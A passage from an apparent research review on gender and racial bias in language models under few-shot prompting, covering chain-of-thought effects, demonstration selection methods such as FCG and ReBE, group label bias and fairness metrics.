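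With eight data points, a 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from about −0.6 to 0.8, so we can't rule out a strong relationship. The two results also aren't directly comparable, because *Bias after Prompting* compares occupations within one model and uses the same measure twice, while Abdullah X compares models and uses two different measures. The applicant profiles also contained relevant evidence, which leaves less room for a stereotype to influence the answer than an ambiguous sentence does. The surname study better supports the conclusion that a model can associate a name with status without the name affecting its decisions.

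The direction of a bias can also change from one task to another. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six models built to return quick decisions without reasoning. One task used ambiguous questions from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. These questions ask which of two people did something but don't give enough evidence to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". On the gender questions, one model never named a person. In four others, 72–81% of the answers that did name someone followed the stereotype. Yet in yes/no decisions about loans, visas and the like, five of the six models slightly favoured women over otherwise identical men, by 0.05 to 0.10 nats in log-odds.

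Havinga also found that counting answers can make a small bias look large. When asked to guess who wrote children's phrases with no clue to gender, one model gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but "girl" made up 89% of its answers that named a girl or a boy. The WinoBias scores are also based on counted answers, so small changes in probability could cause large changes in aggregate bias.

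Text before a question can weaken a stereotype without making the answer fairer. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models choose "he" or "she" for a person of unknown gender, such as a mechanic. Without context, the choices correlated with human ratings of how feminine each role is. When the researchers added a sentence with a pronoun for someone else, such as the mechanic's customer, this correlation weakened or disappeared, and the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's. The added sentence is not a demonstration, but the result shows that when a stereotype weakens, another irrelevant cue may simply have replaced it.

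### Does reasoning before the answer reduce bias?

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and many recent models do so by default. In *Bias after Prompting*, Llama 3 8B's aggregate bias was 34.41% with chain-of-thought, compared with 27.79% zero-shot and 25.72% with three demonstrations. Only the unprompted model was more biased, at 36.87%. These figures contradict an appendix to the paper, which describes chain-of-thought as the fairest way of prompting the model.

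The appendix cites in support *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models via Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2024), which asked models to count the words in a list that definitely refer to women. The list could include jobs such as "nanny". Reasoning made the models less likely to count stereotyped words. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) also found less stereotyping in larger models with stronger reasoning, but these models also differ from weaker ones in other ways.

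Later tests gave mixed results. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) compared five open models with and without chain-of-thought on four sets of ambiguous questions about gender. Chain-of-thought raised the share of correct "unknown" answers on BBQ from 43% to 76% in Llama 3 8B. On questions about socioeconomic status, it lowered that share from 85% to 68% in QwQ, a model trained to reason. When QwQ did name someone, it favoured the stereotype about as strongly as it did without chain-of-thought, so it gave more stereotyped answers overall.

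Reasoning may help more with implicit bias, which appears in indirect tasks even when a model avoids openly biased statements. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, had models assign words to groups, such as words about careers and families to "Ben" or "Julia". A score of 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, and 0 means the choices don't lean either way. The averages below cover 15 stereotypes.

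| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the most convincing because it compares the same model with reasoning on and off. GPT-4.1 and o3 are separate models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference between them. Reasoning had no significant effect on non-social associations, such as the link between "restore" and pleasant words. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may help a model apply the values its developers taught it. This would explain why the effect varies between developers, but Apsel and Jones couldn't test it without access to the models' internals.

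On BBQ, reasoning models now make few mistakes when a question lacks the evidence to answer it. *BiasTrace* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) found error rates of 0.16–2.28% on these ambiguous questions in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models. Between 48% and 83% of the errors matched the stereotype. Both wrong answers name a person, so an unbiased model's errors would match the stereotype about half the time, and the lower end of that range shows no stereotyping. A prompt that warned against bias reduced Qwen3-14B's errors on ambiguous questions from 1.30% to 0.16%. But it raised errors from 11% to 29% on questions with enough evidence to answer, mostly because the model wrongly answered "unknown".

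*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of training a model to reason, as opposed to letting it reason on a given question, by comparing reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. With ordinary prompts, fine-tuning on written reasoning left the rate of stereotyped responses about the same (4.46%, compared with 4.91% before). Of the three training methods studied, reinforcement learning increased stereotyping the most.

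The least favourable evidence comes from decisions about individuals. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters pairs of personal profiles that differed only in sex or race. The models predicted income, reoffending or credit default, with and without reasoning. Reasoning removed 620 disagreements within pairs but created 3,508, raising the share of pairs with different predictions from 1.7% to 8.6%.

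Much of that increase may be instability rather than social bias. Changing one word can redirect a long chain of reasoning, whatever the word means. Separating the two would require pairs that differ in an equally small detail unrelated to sex or race. The new disagreements also went in both directions, and the gap between groups widened in four of the nine combinations of model and task, narrowed in four and barely changed in one. QwQ's predictions of reoffending are harder to attribute to instability. In 269 of its new disagreements it predicted reoffending only for the non-white version of the profile, and in 82 only for the white version.

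## How does the choice of demonstrations change the treatment of social groups?

People who write few-shot prompts usually choose demonstrations to raise accuracy. *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues, 2023) examines how this affects performance gaps between social groups. The study tested twelve models, none newer than 2023, with ten demonstrations and with none. The models predicted people's occupations from biographies of women and men, judged the sentiment of tweets in African-American and Standard American English, and detected offensive posts aimed at different racial groups. The fairness score is 100 minus the largest difference in true positive rate between groups, in percentage points, so 100 means equal rates.

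Adding random demonstrations improved macro-F1 about 70% of the time and made fairness worse about 60% of the time. The second figure is weak evidence by itself. Twelve models and three tasks give 36 comparisons, and a fair coin would land heads in 60% or more of 36 tosses about one time in eight. The averages show more:

| Demonstrations | F1: offensive posts | F1: biographies | F1: tweets | Fairness: offensive posts | Fairness: biographies | Fairness: tweets |
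|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 38.8 | 39.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 |
| Random | 49.6 | 66.0 | 42.9 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 97.1 |
| Most similar to the query | 52.1 | 62.3 | 50.9 | 77.5 | 90.8 | 97.7 |
| From the query's own group | 49.2 | 65.8 | 43.2 | 80.0 | 89.2 | 94.6 |
| Representative of all groups | 50.6 | 64.4 | 43.0 | 82.2 | 89.6 | 96.8 |

Part of the zero-shot advantage in fairness is an artefact, because the averages include models that did worse than random guessing, and a model that fails equally for every group gets a high fairness score. On offensive posts, only five models beat a random classifier both with and without random demonstrations. Adding the demonstrations lowered fairness in four of the five, and average fairness dropped from 86.8 to 75.5, so the improvement of failing models does not fully explain the loss on this task.

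Choosing demonstrations from the query's own group was the least successful strategy across models and datasets, although Aguirre and colleagues had expected it to help. On average, results were about a point fairer than with random demonstrations on two tasks and 2.5 points less fair on the third. Selecting demonstrations by similarity already drew about 80% of them from the query's group, but requiring all of them to come from that group often lowered performance sharply. Choosing varied demonstrations from within the group often improved both performance and fairness. Aguirre and colleagues don't explain why the two methods differed.

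### The average draw and the worst draw

A selection method can pick quite different demonstrations each time it runs. In *The Silent Amplifier*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each method with several random seeds and recorded the average and maximum bias. Their main dataset has 8,640 sentences about a person's feelings, in which a name or pronoun signals gender or race. The model labels each sentence as anger, fear, joy or sadness. One of their measures is the largest gender gap in true positive rate across the four emotions.

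With random demonstrations, this gap averaged 0.18 in OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, and reached 0.47 in the worst draw. The following true positive rates probably come from that draw:

| Emotion | Zero-shot: women | Zero-shot: men | Gap | Few-shot: women | Few-shot: men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Fear | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
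| Joy | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sadness | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Without demonstrations, the model recognised sadness somewhat more often in sentences about men. With them, it recognised 88% of the sad sentences about women but only 42% of those about men, and it labelled 54% of the sad sentences about men as fear. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that demonstrations strengthen spurious links between gender and emotion. But the gaps for the other three emotions shrank or disappeared. The mean of the four gaps fell from 0.21 to 0.14, while the largest rose from 0.32 to 0.46, so whether this draw of demonstrations looks fairer depends on which measure is used.

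The paper's claim that demonstrations amplify bias rests mainly on the maximum bias across draws, which exceeded the zero-shot maximum by an amount that varied by model. The maximum matters to a deployer who writes one prompt and uses it for every case, because that single draw may be a bad one. The average is more informative for someone who draws new demonstrations for every query.

A maximum also grows with the number of draws and with the noise in each measurement. The smallest non-zero entries in the published results for OPT-6.7B are 0.04, which would be one sentence in 25. If each combination of emotion and gender had 25 sentences, a model with no gender bias and a true positive rate of 0.81 would show a largest gap of about 0.16 on average by chance, close to OPT-6.7B's average of 0.18. A gap of 0.46 is too large to attribute to chance in this way, but it is an extreme case from the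 model whose results fluctuated most.

Choosing demonstrations that were both relevant to the query and different from one another raised OPT-13B's average accuracy from 0.82 to 0.89, but the largest gap between social groups in the worst draw of demonstrations stayed at 0.38.

### ReBE: a learned prefix

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called ReBE, short for "Remind with Bias-aware Embedding". It puts several virtual tokens at the front of the prompt. These are vectors that don't correspond to any word, and training adjusts them while the model's own weights stay fixed. The training minimises

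$$L = \alpha L_{\text{acc}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{bias}},$$

where *L*_acc penalises wrong labels and α sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. The second term is a contrastive loss, which pulls some representations together and pushes others apart:

$$L_{\text{bias}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j \in P(i)} -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}.$$

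Here *z*ᵢ is the model's vector for sentence *i*, and *N* is the number of training sentences. *P*(*i*) contains sentences with the same emotion but the other gender, and *A*(*i*) contains sentences with the same gender but a different emotion. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to similarity. For "He feels sad", the loss falls when the vector moves towards "She feels sad" and away from "He feels happy". The vector should then depend more on emotion and less on gender.

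These are the results for OPT-6.7B. The last two columns refer to the emotion with the largest gap in true positive rate.

| Method | Accuracy | Average gap | Gap in the worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Gender-balanced demonstrations | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Relevant and varied demonstrations | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Random demonstrations with ReBE | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
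| Relevant and varied demonstrations with ReBE | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

When demonstrations were selected at random, ReBE cut the worst gap by almost a third. Balancing the demonstrations by gender did nearly as well and lost less accuracy. Choosing relevant and varied demonstrations beat random selection with ReBE in all three columns, and adding ReBE there brought only a small further gain.

Guo and colleagues also trained the prefix for GPT-J with each of the two terms in the loss alone. The contrastive term alone reduced the average gap to 0.02, but accuracy fell to 0.26, about the same as guessing among four labels. Training for accuracy alone gave an accuracy of 0.86 and an average gap of 0.13, while the full method gave 0.84 and 0.14. The full method had a smaller gap in the worst draw (0.22 against 0.29) but did slightly worse on a related measure of false positives. These results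 only weakly support the paper's conclusion that the contrastive term is what reduces bias. The main ReBE tests also used only models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, released in 2021 and 2022.

### When one group carries the positive label

A prompt can have equal numbers of each label and each group and still associate one group with one label. Suppose it contains ten images of light skin and ten of dark skin, and half of the images show a malignant lesion. The malignant ones could be five of each skin tone, or two light and eight dark. Majority label bias would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on how often each label occurs overall. *BiasICL* tested for a separate effect, group majority label bias, in which a model tends to predict the label that was most frequent among demonstrations from the query's group.

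The test compares two differences:

$$\Delta_{\text{demo}} = P_{\text{demo}}(y{=}1 \mid g{=}1) - P_{\text{demo}}(y{=}1 \mid g{=}0),$$

$$\Delta_{\text{pred}} = P_{\text{test}}(\hat{y}{=}1 \mid g{=}1) - P_{\text{test}}(\hat{y}{=}1 \mid g{=}0).$$

The first is the gap between groups *g* in how often the demonstrations have a positive label. It is 0 for the five-and-five prompt and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the other. The second is the gap between groups in the model's predictions on a test set where both have the same disease rate. If raising the first gap also raises the second while the number of demonstrations stays constant, the model has picked up the link between group and label.

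In tests of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on skin lesions, the predicted rates of malignancy for light and dark skin differed by up to 30 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the largest difference between women and men was closer to 10 points. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on how well a model can recognise the group, since the models identified skin tone very accurately but were much less accurate at identifying a patient's sex from an X-ray. This explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in disease, image type and overall disease rate, so comparing them can't establish it.

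Group rates in the demonstrations can give the model useful information, for example when they reflect that a disease really is more common in one group. The paper therefore advises developers to match the label rates in the prompt to those of the target population, within each group as well as overall. A model that follows the demonstrations does harm when they misstate those rates, or when the rates reflect past discrimination.

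Matching malignancy rates across skin tones in the demonstrations did not guarantee equal treatment either. With no demonstrations, GPT-4o showed little difference between skin tones, but as matched demonstrations were added, it began to predict malignancy about 10 points more often for dark skin. Gemini 1.5 Pro started with a 20-point difference in the same direction, and balanced demonstrations reduced it only modestly. GPT-4o's F1 rose for patients with dark skin and fell for those with light skin, whether the demonstrations showed dark skin, light skin or both, so something other than the mix of skin tones must contribute to these changes. However, the test set had only about 13 malignant lesions per group, so a few cases could change these scores considerably.

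### Deliberately skewed demonstrations

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ran a similar test on text. The models had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using US census records from the 1990s (the Adult dataset). Each prompt had 32 demonstrations. At the most extreme setting, all the men in the demonstrations were high earners and none of the women were. In the test set, men and women were equally likely to be high earners. The test measured the selection-rate gap, which is the difference between groups in the share of people given the positive label, correctly or not.

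| Gap between men and women in the demonstrations | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-3.5: selection-rate gap | GPT-4: accuracy | GPT-4: selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5% | 0.033 | 72.0% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 69.5% | 0.026 | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 70.5% | 0.12 | 79.0% | 0.28 |

The extreme skew nearly tripled GPT-4's gap, but the intermediate skew made no visible difference. The test set had only 200 people, so sampling error in each gap could be around 0.07, which could have hidden a moderate effect. Accuracy was highest with the most skewed prompt, so a deployer who compared the three prompts by accuracy alone would have chosen the one that treated women and men most differently.

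The same study also tested balanced demonstrations on a test set in which men were more often high earners than women. Going from 16 to 32 demonstrations lowered GPT-4's selection-rate gap from 0.38 to 0.30 and its accuracy from 78% to 75%. The gap with no demonstrations was 0.71, but this baseline may not be comparable, because the paper elsewhere reports the experiment's zero-shot results for GPT-3.5 as results for a more skewed test set.

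### Does it help to show more of the minority group?

If demonstrations influence how a model treats a group, showing more members of a disadvantaged group might help that group. Hu, Liu and Du (2024) tested this with five models, including GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*. The results below are for GPT-3.5 on the Adult dataset, where women are the minority. The equalized odds gap is the larger of two gaps between women and men, one in true positive rate and the other in false positive rate.

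| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | 0.223 | 0.320 |
| Half women, labels balanced | 0.731 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| All women, labels balanced | 0.733 | 0.158 | 0.186 |
| All women, all with the same label | 0.723 | 0.156 | 0.191 |

In these figures, most of the improvement in fairness comes from having demonstrations at all, although Hu and colleagues conclude that prioritising the minority group greatly improves it. Replacing the men in the demonstrations with women narrowed the selection-rate gap by only one more percentage point, and the change in the equalized odds gap was smaller than its standard error. The last row is hard to interpret because the paper describes its labels as all low-income in one place and all high-income in another.

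A second experiment gives better evidence that gender in the demonstrations matters. The researchers took demonstrations of women, half of them high earners, and changed the recorded gender to male. The selection-rate gap widened from 0.145 to 0.227. Changing male to female in another set narrowed the gap from 0.203 to 0.168. Occupation, education and everything else in the records stayed the same, so the word for gender must have caused the changes.

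Relabelling the women mainly affected predictions about men, whose true positive rate rose from 0.74 to 0.80 and false positive rate from 0.27 to 0.31. For women, the true positive rate barely changed and the false positive rate fell from 0.10 to 0.05. One possible explanation is that a prompt in which half the people are high earners raises the model's estimate for whichever group those people belong to, as group majority label bias would predict. But each result comes from a single set of demonstrations, so the sizes of the changes may not be typical.

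*Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that demographic imbalance among demonstrations causes group gaps. Across three selection methods and three attributes (gender, race and ethnicity), the correlation between this imbalance and the accuracy gap was 0.67. If the correlation rests on nine data points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.92. Without any demonstrations, the open vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B already had gaps of 5 percentage points for gender, 11 for race and 13 for ethnicity in the main test, on glaucoma images. Ethnicity also had the most unbalanced demonstrations, so the correlation could partly reflect these existing gaps.

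The paper's own method, FADS, picks demonstrations that are similar to the query while balancing groups and labels. In the main test, it reduced the average gap to 5.75 points, barely below the 6.08 points for random selection. It was the best method for ethnicity but worse than random selection for race. The results listed for FADS in another table are the same ones listed for plain similarity selection in the main table, so even its small average advantage is uncertain.

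### Searching for fairer demonstrations

Balancing the groups treats all members of a group as interchangeable, although some demonstrations may help more than others. A method that learns which demonstrations are useful can worsen bias if it learns from biased records. *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (2024) points out that when the majority group has more positive labels, associating that group with positive labels improves the method's predictions, so it may select demonstrations that reinforce the association. Fairness-aware methods therefore include the gap between groups in the criterion for choosing demonstrations.

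Hu and colleagues call their method FCG, for "Fairness via Clustering-Genetic". On Adult, it works as follows:

1. Divide the training records into four subgroups by gender and income label.
2. Group similar records in each subgroup into eight clusters, and keep the five records nearest each cluster's centre. This leaves 40 candidates per subgroup.
3. Draw a few candidates as demonstrations and test them on a separate validation set. Candidates with higher scores are more likely to be drawn.
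4. Update the score of each candidate drawn, repeat for ten rounds, and use the candidates with the highest average scores.

The score for a set of demonstrations is

$$s = \alpha \max(\Delta_{\text{pred}}, p) + (1-\alpha)\max(\Delta_{\text{fair}}, p).$$

In this formula, Δ_pred is the improvement in F1 over zero-shot prompting and Δ_fair is the improvement in fairness. The constant *p*, set at 0.05, is a minimum that prevents unsuccessful candidates from being excluded. With α = 0.5, the two improvements are weighted equally.

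With eight female demonstrations and balanced labels, choosing the demonstrations with FCG instead of at random reduced GPT-3.5's selection-rate gap from 0.152 to 0.066 and raised its accuracy from 74.8% to 77.9%. Both sets contained only women, so the gain came from which women were chosen. However, the scores of individual candidates must be rough, because FCG draws eight of the 40 candidates in each of ten rounds, so each is tested only about twice.

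FCG uses the same validation set for all queries, whereas *SMITE* (Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty, 2025) builds one for each batch of queries, from the training record closest to each query within the same group. Its algorithm starts with one other similar record per query and measures the error each produces on this validation set. It then adds another neighbour for the query whose records do worst. After several rounds, it keeps the combined set with the lowest error, a weighted sum of the share of wrong answers and the selection-rate gap. Working in batches lets the method account for a gap between groups, which cannot be measured from a single query.

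In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) select demonstrations for each query from similar records of people of the same gender, and set the share of positive labels separately for women and men. Because each prompt contains only one gender, the method in effect uses majority label bias to shift predictions for the two groups by different amounts. In Llama 3 8B, increasing the share of positive labels in the prompts for women raised their selection rate until it exceeded that of men. Randomly chosen records did not produce this trend, which suggests that label proportions have more influence when the examples resemble the query.

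In Mistral 7B, the method raised the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one from 0.36 to 0.93 on Adult, while accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. On a newer census dataset, the model came to select women and men almost equally often (the ratio rose from 0.86 to 0.99), but its errors became less evenly spread between them (the corresponding ratio for error rates fell from 0.89 to 0.59). Cherepanova and colleagues used selection rates on the test set to choose the label proportions, so the reported ratios are probably optimistic.

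A cruder way to change the labels is to flip them. With flipped labels, GPT-3.5's gap in true positive rate on Adult was 0.037 in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2023), compared with 0.483 zero-shot. But these labels were wrong, and Cherepanova and colleagues note that classification performance dropped considerably. A small gap is of little value if the predictions are unreliable for everyone, as with the weakest models in the first table.

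### Tests from 2026

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, retested many of these strategies, including minority-only demonstrations, flipped labels and FCG. Their tests covered six tasks about income, reoffending and credit, and mainly used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024. For comparison, they applied eight established fairness methods to conventional classifiers trained on the full data. The conventional methods were 48–60% fairer on average, depending on the metric, and 11% more accurate. Stronger language models did not reverse the result.

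The study traces much of the earlier optimism to test sets with equal numbers from every combination of group and label. Compared with realistic proportions, such test sets improved the fairness scores of the language-model methods by 36–138%. Part of this follows from the definition of the selection-rate gap. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for both women and men. If half of each group are high earners, it selects 50% of both, and the gap is zero. If 30% of men and 10% of women are high earners, it selects

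$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38 \quad\text{of the men and}\quad 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26 \quad\text{of the women.}$$

The gap is now 0.12, although the model has not changed. *DecodingTrust* used a balanced test set because it isolates the bias that the demonstrations add, but results on such a set are a poor predictor of the selection rates that a deployer will see.

*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found racial gaps on Adult with every model and selection strategy it tested, including a model with a billion parameters. The gaps varied more with the strategy than with the model. Without demonstrations, the models had negligible gaps but performed at chance, so the demonstrations did not make a fair, working classifier unfair. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the models gave everyone the same label even with demonstrations, which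 made accuracy and the group gaps uninformative.

Evidence on current frontier models comes mostly from prompts without demonstrations. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the current generation, with pairs of résumés for 24,024 job postings per model. Only one model favoured names associated with White applicants. The standard prompt was an instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no", without past decisions as examples. The experiments on group majority label bias and deliberately skewed demonstrations used commercial models from 2024 or earlier, so it is unknown how much a skewed set of past hires would change the decisions of the models in this audit.

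## By what internal route could a demographic cue affect the prediction?

A model might treat Susan differently from Steven for two reasons. The demonstrations may link gender to the label, and the model may learn this link along with the rest of the task (the demonstration route). Alternatively, the name in the query may activate a stereotype from training, whatever the demonstrations contain (the stereotype route). Both routes can produce the same group gap, but better demonstrations are more likely to help when the gap comes from the demonstration route.

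### Telling the two routes apart

Suppose a model screens applicants for a job as a mechanic. The following prompt opens the demonstration route:

```
James, 6 years of experience -> yes
Maria, 6 years of experience -> no
David, 2 years of experience -> yes
Anna, 2 years of experience -> no
Susan, 4 years of experience ->
```

Experience is no help here, because each level appears once with "yes" and once with "no". Gender predicts the label perfectly. In the next prompt, experience predicts the label and gender doesn't:

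```
James, 6 years of experience -> yes
Maria, 6 years of experience -> yes
David, 2 years of experience -> no
Anna, 2 years of experience -> no
Susan, 4 years of experience ->
```

If the model still favours Steven over Susan, the demonstrations can't have taught it to do so, and a stereotype is the likely cause.

A gap on the gender-linked prompt is harder to interpret, because the stereotype that mechanics are men pushes in the same direction as the demonstrations. To separate the two influences, one can swap the names within each pair (James with Maria, David with Anna) and leave the labels where they are. Let *G* be the margin of "yes" over "no" for Steven minus the same margin for Susan. If training contributes *T* to this gap and the demonstrations contribute *D*, then

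$$G_{\text{original}} = T + D, \qquad G_{\text{swapped}} = T - D.$$

Gao and Gao used this arithmetic to separate word meaning from demonstrated labels. With invented gaps of 1.4 and −0.6 nats, *T* is 0.4 and *D* is 1.0. Label bias cancels out of *G* if it shifts Steven's and Susan's margins equally. As a check, the experience-based prompt should give a gap of about 0.4. A different result would mean that the influences don't simply add up, perhaps because models learn a link more easily when it fits a stereotype, or because the stereotype has less influence when the prediction can be based on experience.

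*DecodingTrust* included part of this test. GPT-4's selection-rate gap was 0.10 when sex and income were unrelated in the demonstrations and 0.28 when the demonstrations tied income to sex, which suggests the demonstration route. The 0.10 gap, like the 0.21 gap with no demonstrations, could come from a stereotype, from other details in the records that differ between women and men, such as occupation, or from sampling error. The study had no prompt in which the women were the high earners, so it can't separate *T* from *D*.

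Even the full test would show only where an association came from, not its path through the model. For example, a stereotype might lead the model to represent Susan as less experienced than Steven. Reader heads would then match Susan to the demonstrations labelled "no", and the stereotype would act through the demonstrations' label tokens. Replacing "yes" and "no" with "foo" and "bar" would help detect this. These words get their meaning only from the demonstrations, so any gap that remained on the experience-based prompt would have to pass through the demonstrations.

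### Cues that models pick up from demonstrations

The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) calls unreliable patterns that models learn from demonstrations "acquired shortcuts". Length is a useful case because it has no social meaning. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested five models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on tasks with two labels. They gave the models 16 demonstrations, using the longest available texts for one label and the shortest for the other. They then sorted the test items into six groups by length and measured the accuracy for each label in each group. Accuracy fell on items whose length did not match the demonstrations with the same label. For example, the models were less accurate on a short text if its label had appeared only with long ones.

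The effect generally began at about eight demonstrations and usually grew as Schoch and Ji added more, up to 32. On one dataset, a difference of about three words in average text length between the labels was enough to produce it. Susceptibility did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Long texts also differ from short ones in grammar and vocabulary, so the models may have used a feature that correlates with length rather than length itself. The same problem arises with gender, since a name can also suggest age or class.

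Schoch and Ji also tested the two routes against each other. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on examples that linked length to the label, which put the bias into the weights, and then gave it demonstrations with the opposite link. They report that the demonstrations countered the trained bias. This is encouraging, but 200 fine-tuning examples probably create a shallower association than the many texts from which a model learns a gender stereotype.

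A stronger model can do worse if it is better at finding a misleading pattern in the demonstrations. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task in which models judge whether a person was right to take a bet. In every demonstration, bets with a positive expected value had paid off and bets with a negative one had lost, so a model could answer correctly by looking only at the outcome. On test items where the outcome did not match the expected value, small models answered roughly at random, while larger ones were consistently wrong. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

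The closest social parallel comes from models that write new records instead of labelling existing ones. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) asked four open models of up to 70 billion parameters to write records in the style of the Adult census data, with equal numbers of women and men. In the demonstrations, half of the men were high earners, and the share among women varied. In Mixtral-8x7B's records, the share of high earners among women rose as it rose in the demonstrations, while the share among men stayed near half. This link was stronger with 80 demonstrations than with 20. In all four models, the share changed much more for women than for men, so the models had learned a link between income and one group rather than a general increase in high incomes.

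Recasens and colleagues describe the output as a mixture of two distributions:

$$P_{\text{output}} \approx (1-q)\,P_{\text{default}} + q\,P_{\text{prompt}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{default}}$ is what the model writes without demonstrations, and $P_{\text{prompt}}$ is what it would write if it followed the demonstrations alone. The weight *q* depends on the number of demonstrations. Suppose the model makes 30% of women high earners by default, following the demonstrations alone would make it 80%, and *q* is 0.6. Then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60% of the women in the output would be high earners. Under this equation, the stereotype's share shrinks as demonstrations are added, but the stereotype never disappears. The researchers offer the equation as a conceptual framework and do not estimate *q*.

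The models also learned associations that appear only when attributes are combined. In one test, high incomes in the demonstrations were more common among Black women and white men than among white women and Black men. Granite-8B reproduced this pattern, so balancing the labels by gender and by race separately would not have prevented it. It's less certain that the models would behave this way as classifiers, because a model can write a skewed set of records by adapting whole rows from the prompt, without using gender to decide on a label.

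### Would an ideal predictor use the cue?

A model can use a misleading cue without malfunctioning. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Entangled by Design* that one simple kind of in-context learner always uses such a cue under certain conditions. In their example, the cue is the distortion that a hospital's equipment introduces into its measurements. The distortion has no effect on recovery, but the two are correlated because patient demographics, the hidden common cause, influence both. The mathematics depends only on correlations, so it applies equally well when the cue is a person's gender.

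Let *C* be the relevant signal, such as experience, and *S* the cue, each with a variance of 1. The learner sees *C* and α*S*, where α measures how prominent the cue is. It must predict an outcome *Y*, whose covariances with *C* and *S* are ρ*_C* and ρ*_S*. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The learner performs ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. The penalty has strength λ.
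- *C* and *S* are uncorrelated.
- *S* correlates with *Y* in the demonstrations.

The weights of ridge regression, given unlimited data, are

$$w = (\Sigma_X + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Sigma_{XY},$$

where Σ*_X* holds the variances and covariances of the inputs and Σ*_XY* their covariances with the outcome. Because *C* and *S* are uncorrelated, Σ*_X* is diagonal, and the weight of each feature depends only on that feature:

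$$w_S = \frac{\rho_S}{\alpha + \lambda/\alpha} \quad\text{for the cue and}\quad w_C = \frac{\rho_C}{1+\lambda} \quad\text{for the relevant signal.}$$

The weight on the cue is zero only if ρ*_S* is zero. A stronger penalty shrinks this weight without removing it, and may shrink the relevant weight just as much. With ρ*_C* = 0.6, ρ*_S* = 0.3 and α = 1, a penalty of 0.001 gives weights of about 0.60 and 0.30, and a penalty of 1 gives 0.30 and 0.15. More demonstrations don't remove the weight either, because they bring the learner's estimate closer to *w_S*, not to zero. Using the cue helps prediction as long as new cases follow the same correlation. It becomes a problem when the correlation changes, or when the demonstrated labels record decisions that the deployer doesn't want to repeat.

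The assumption that *C* and *S* are uncorrelated matters a great deal when the cue is a social group. If their correlation is *r* and the penalty is negligible, the weight on the cue becomes

$$w_S = \frac{\rho_S - r\rho_C}{1-r^2}.$$

With *r* = 0.5 and the same covariances as before, the numerator is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. The cue still correlates with the outcome, but an ideal linear predictor gives it no weight because it adds nothing to what the relevant features already predict. This would happen if past employers hired fewer women only because fewer had the experience, and the records state each person's experience. If employers also turned down women who were as experienced as the men they hired, gender would add information about the label, and the predictor would use it. With only a few demonstrations, a model could easily confuse the two cases.

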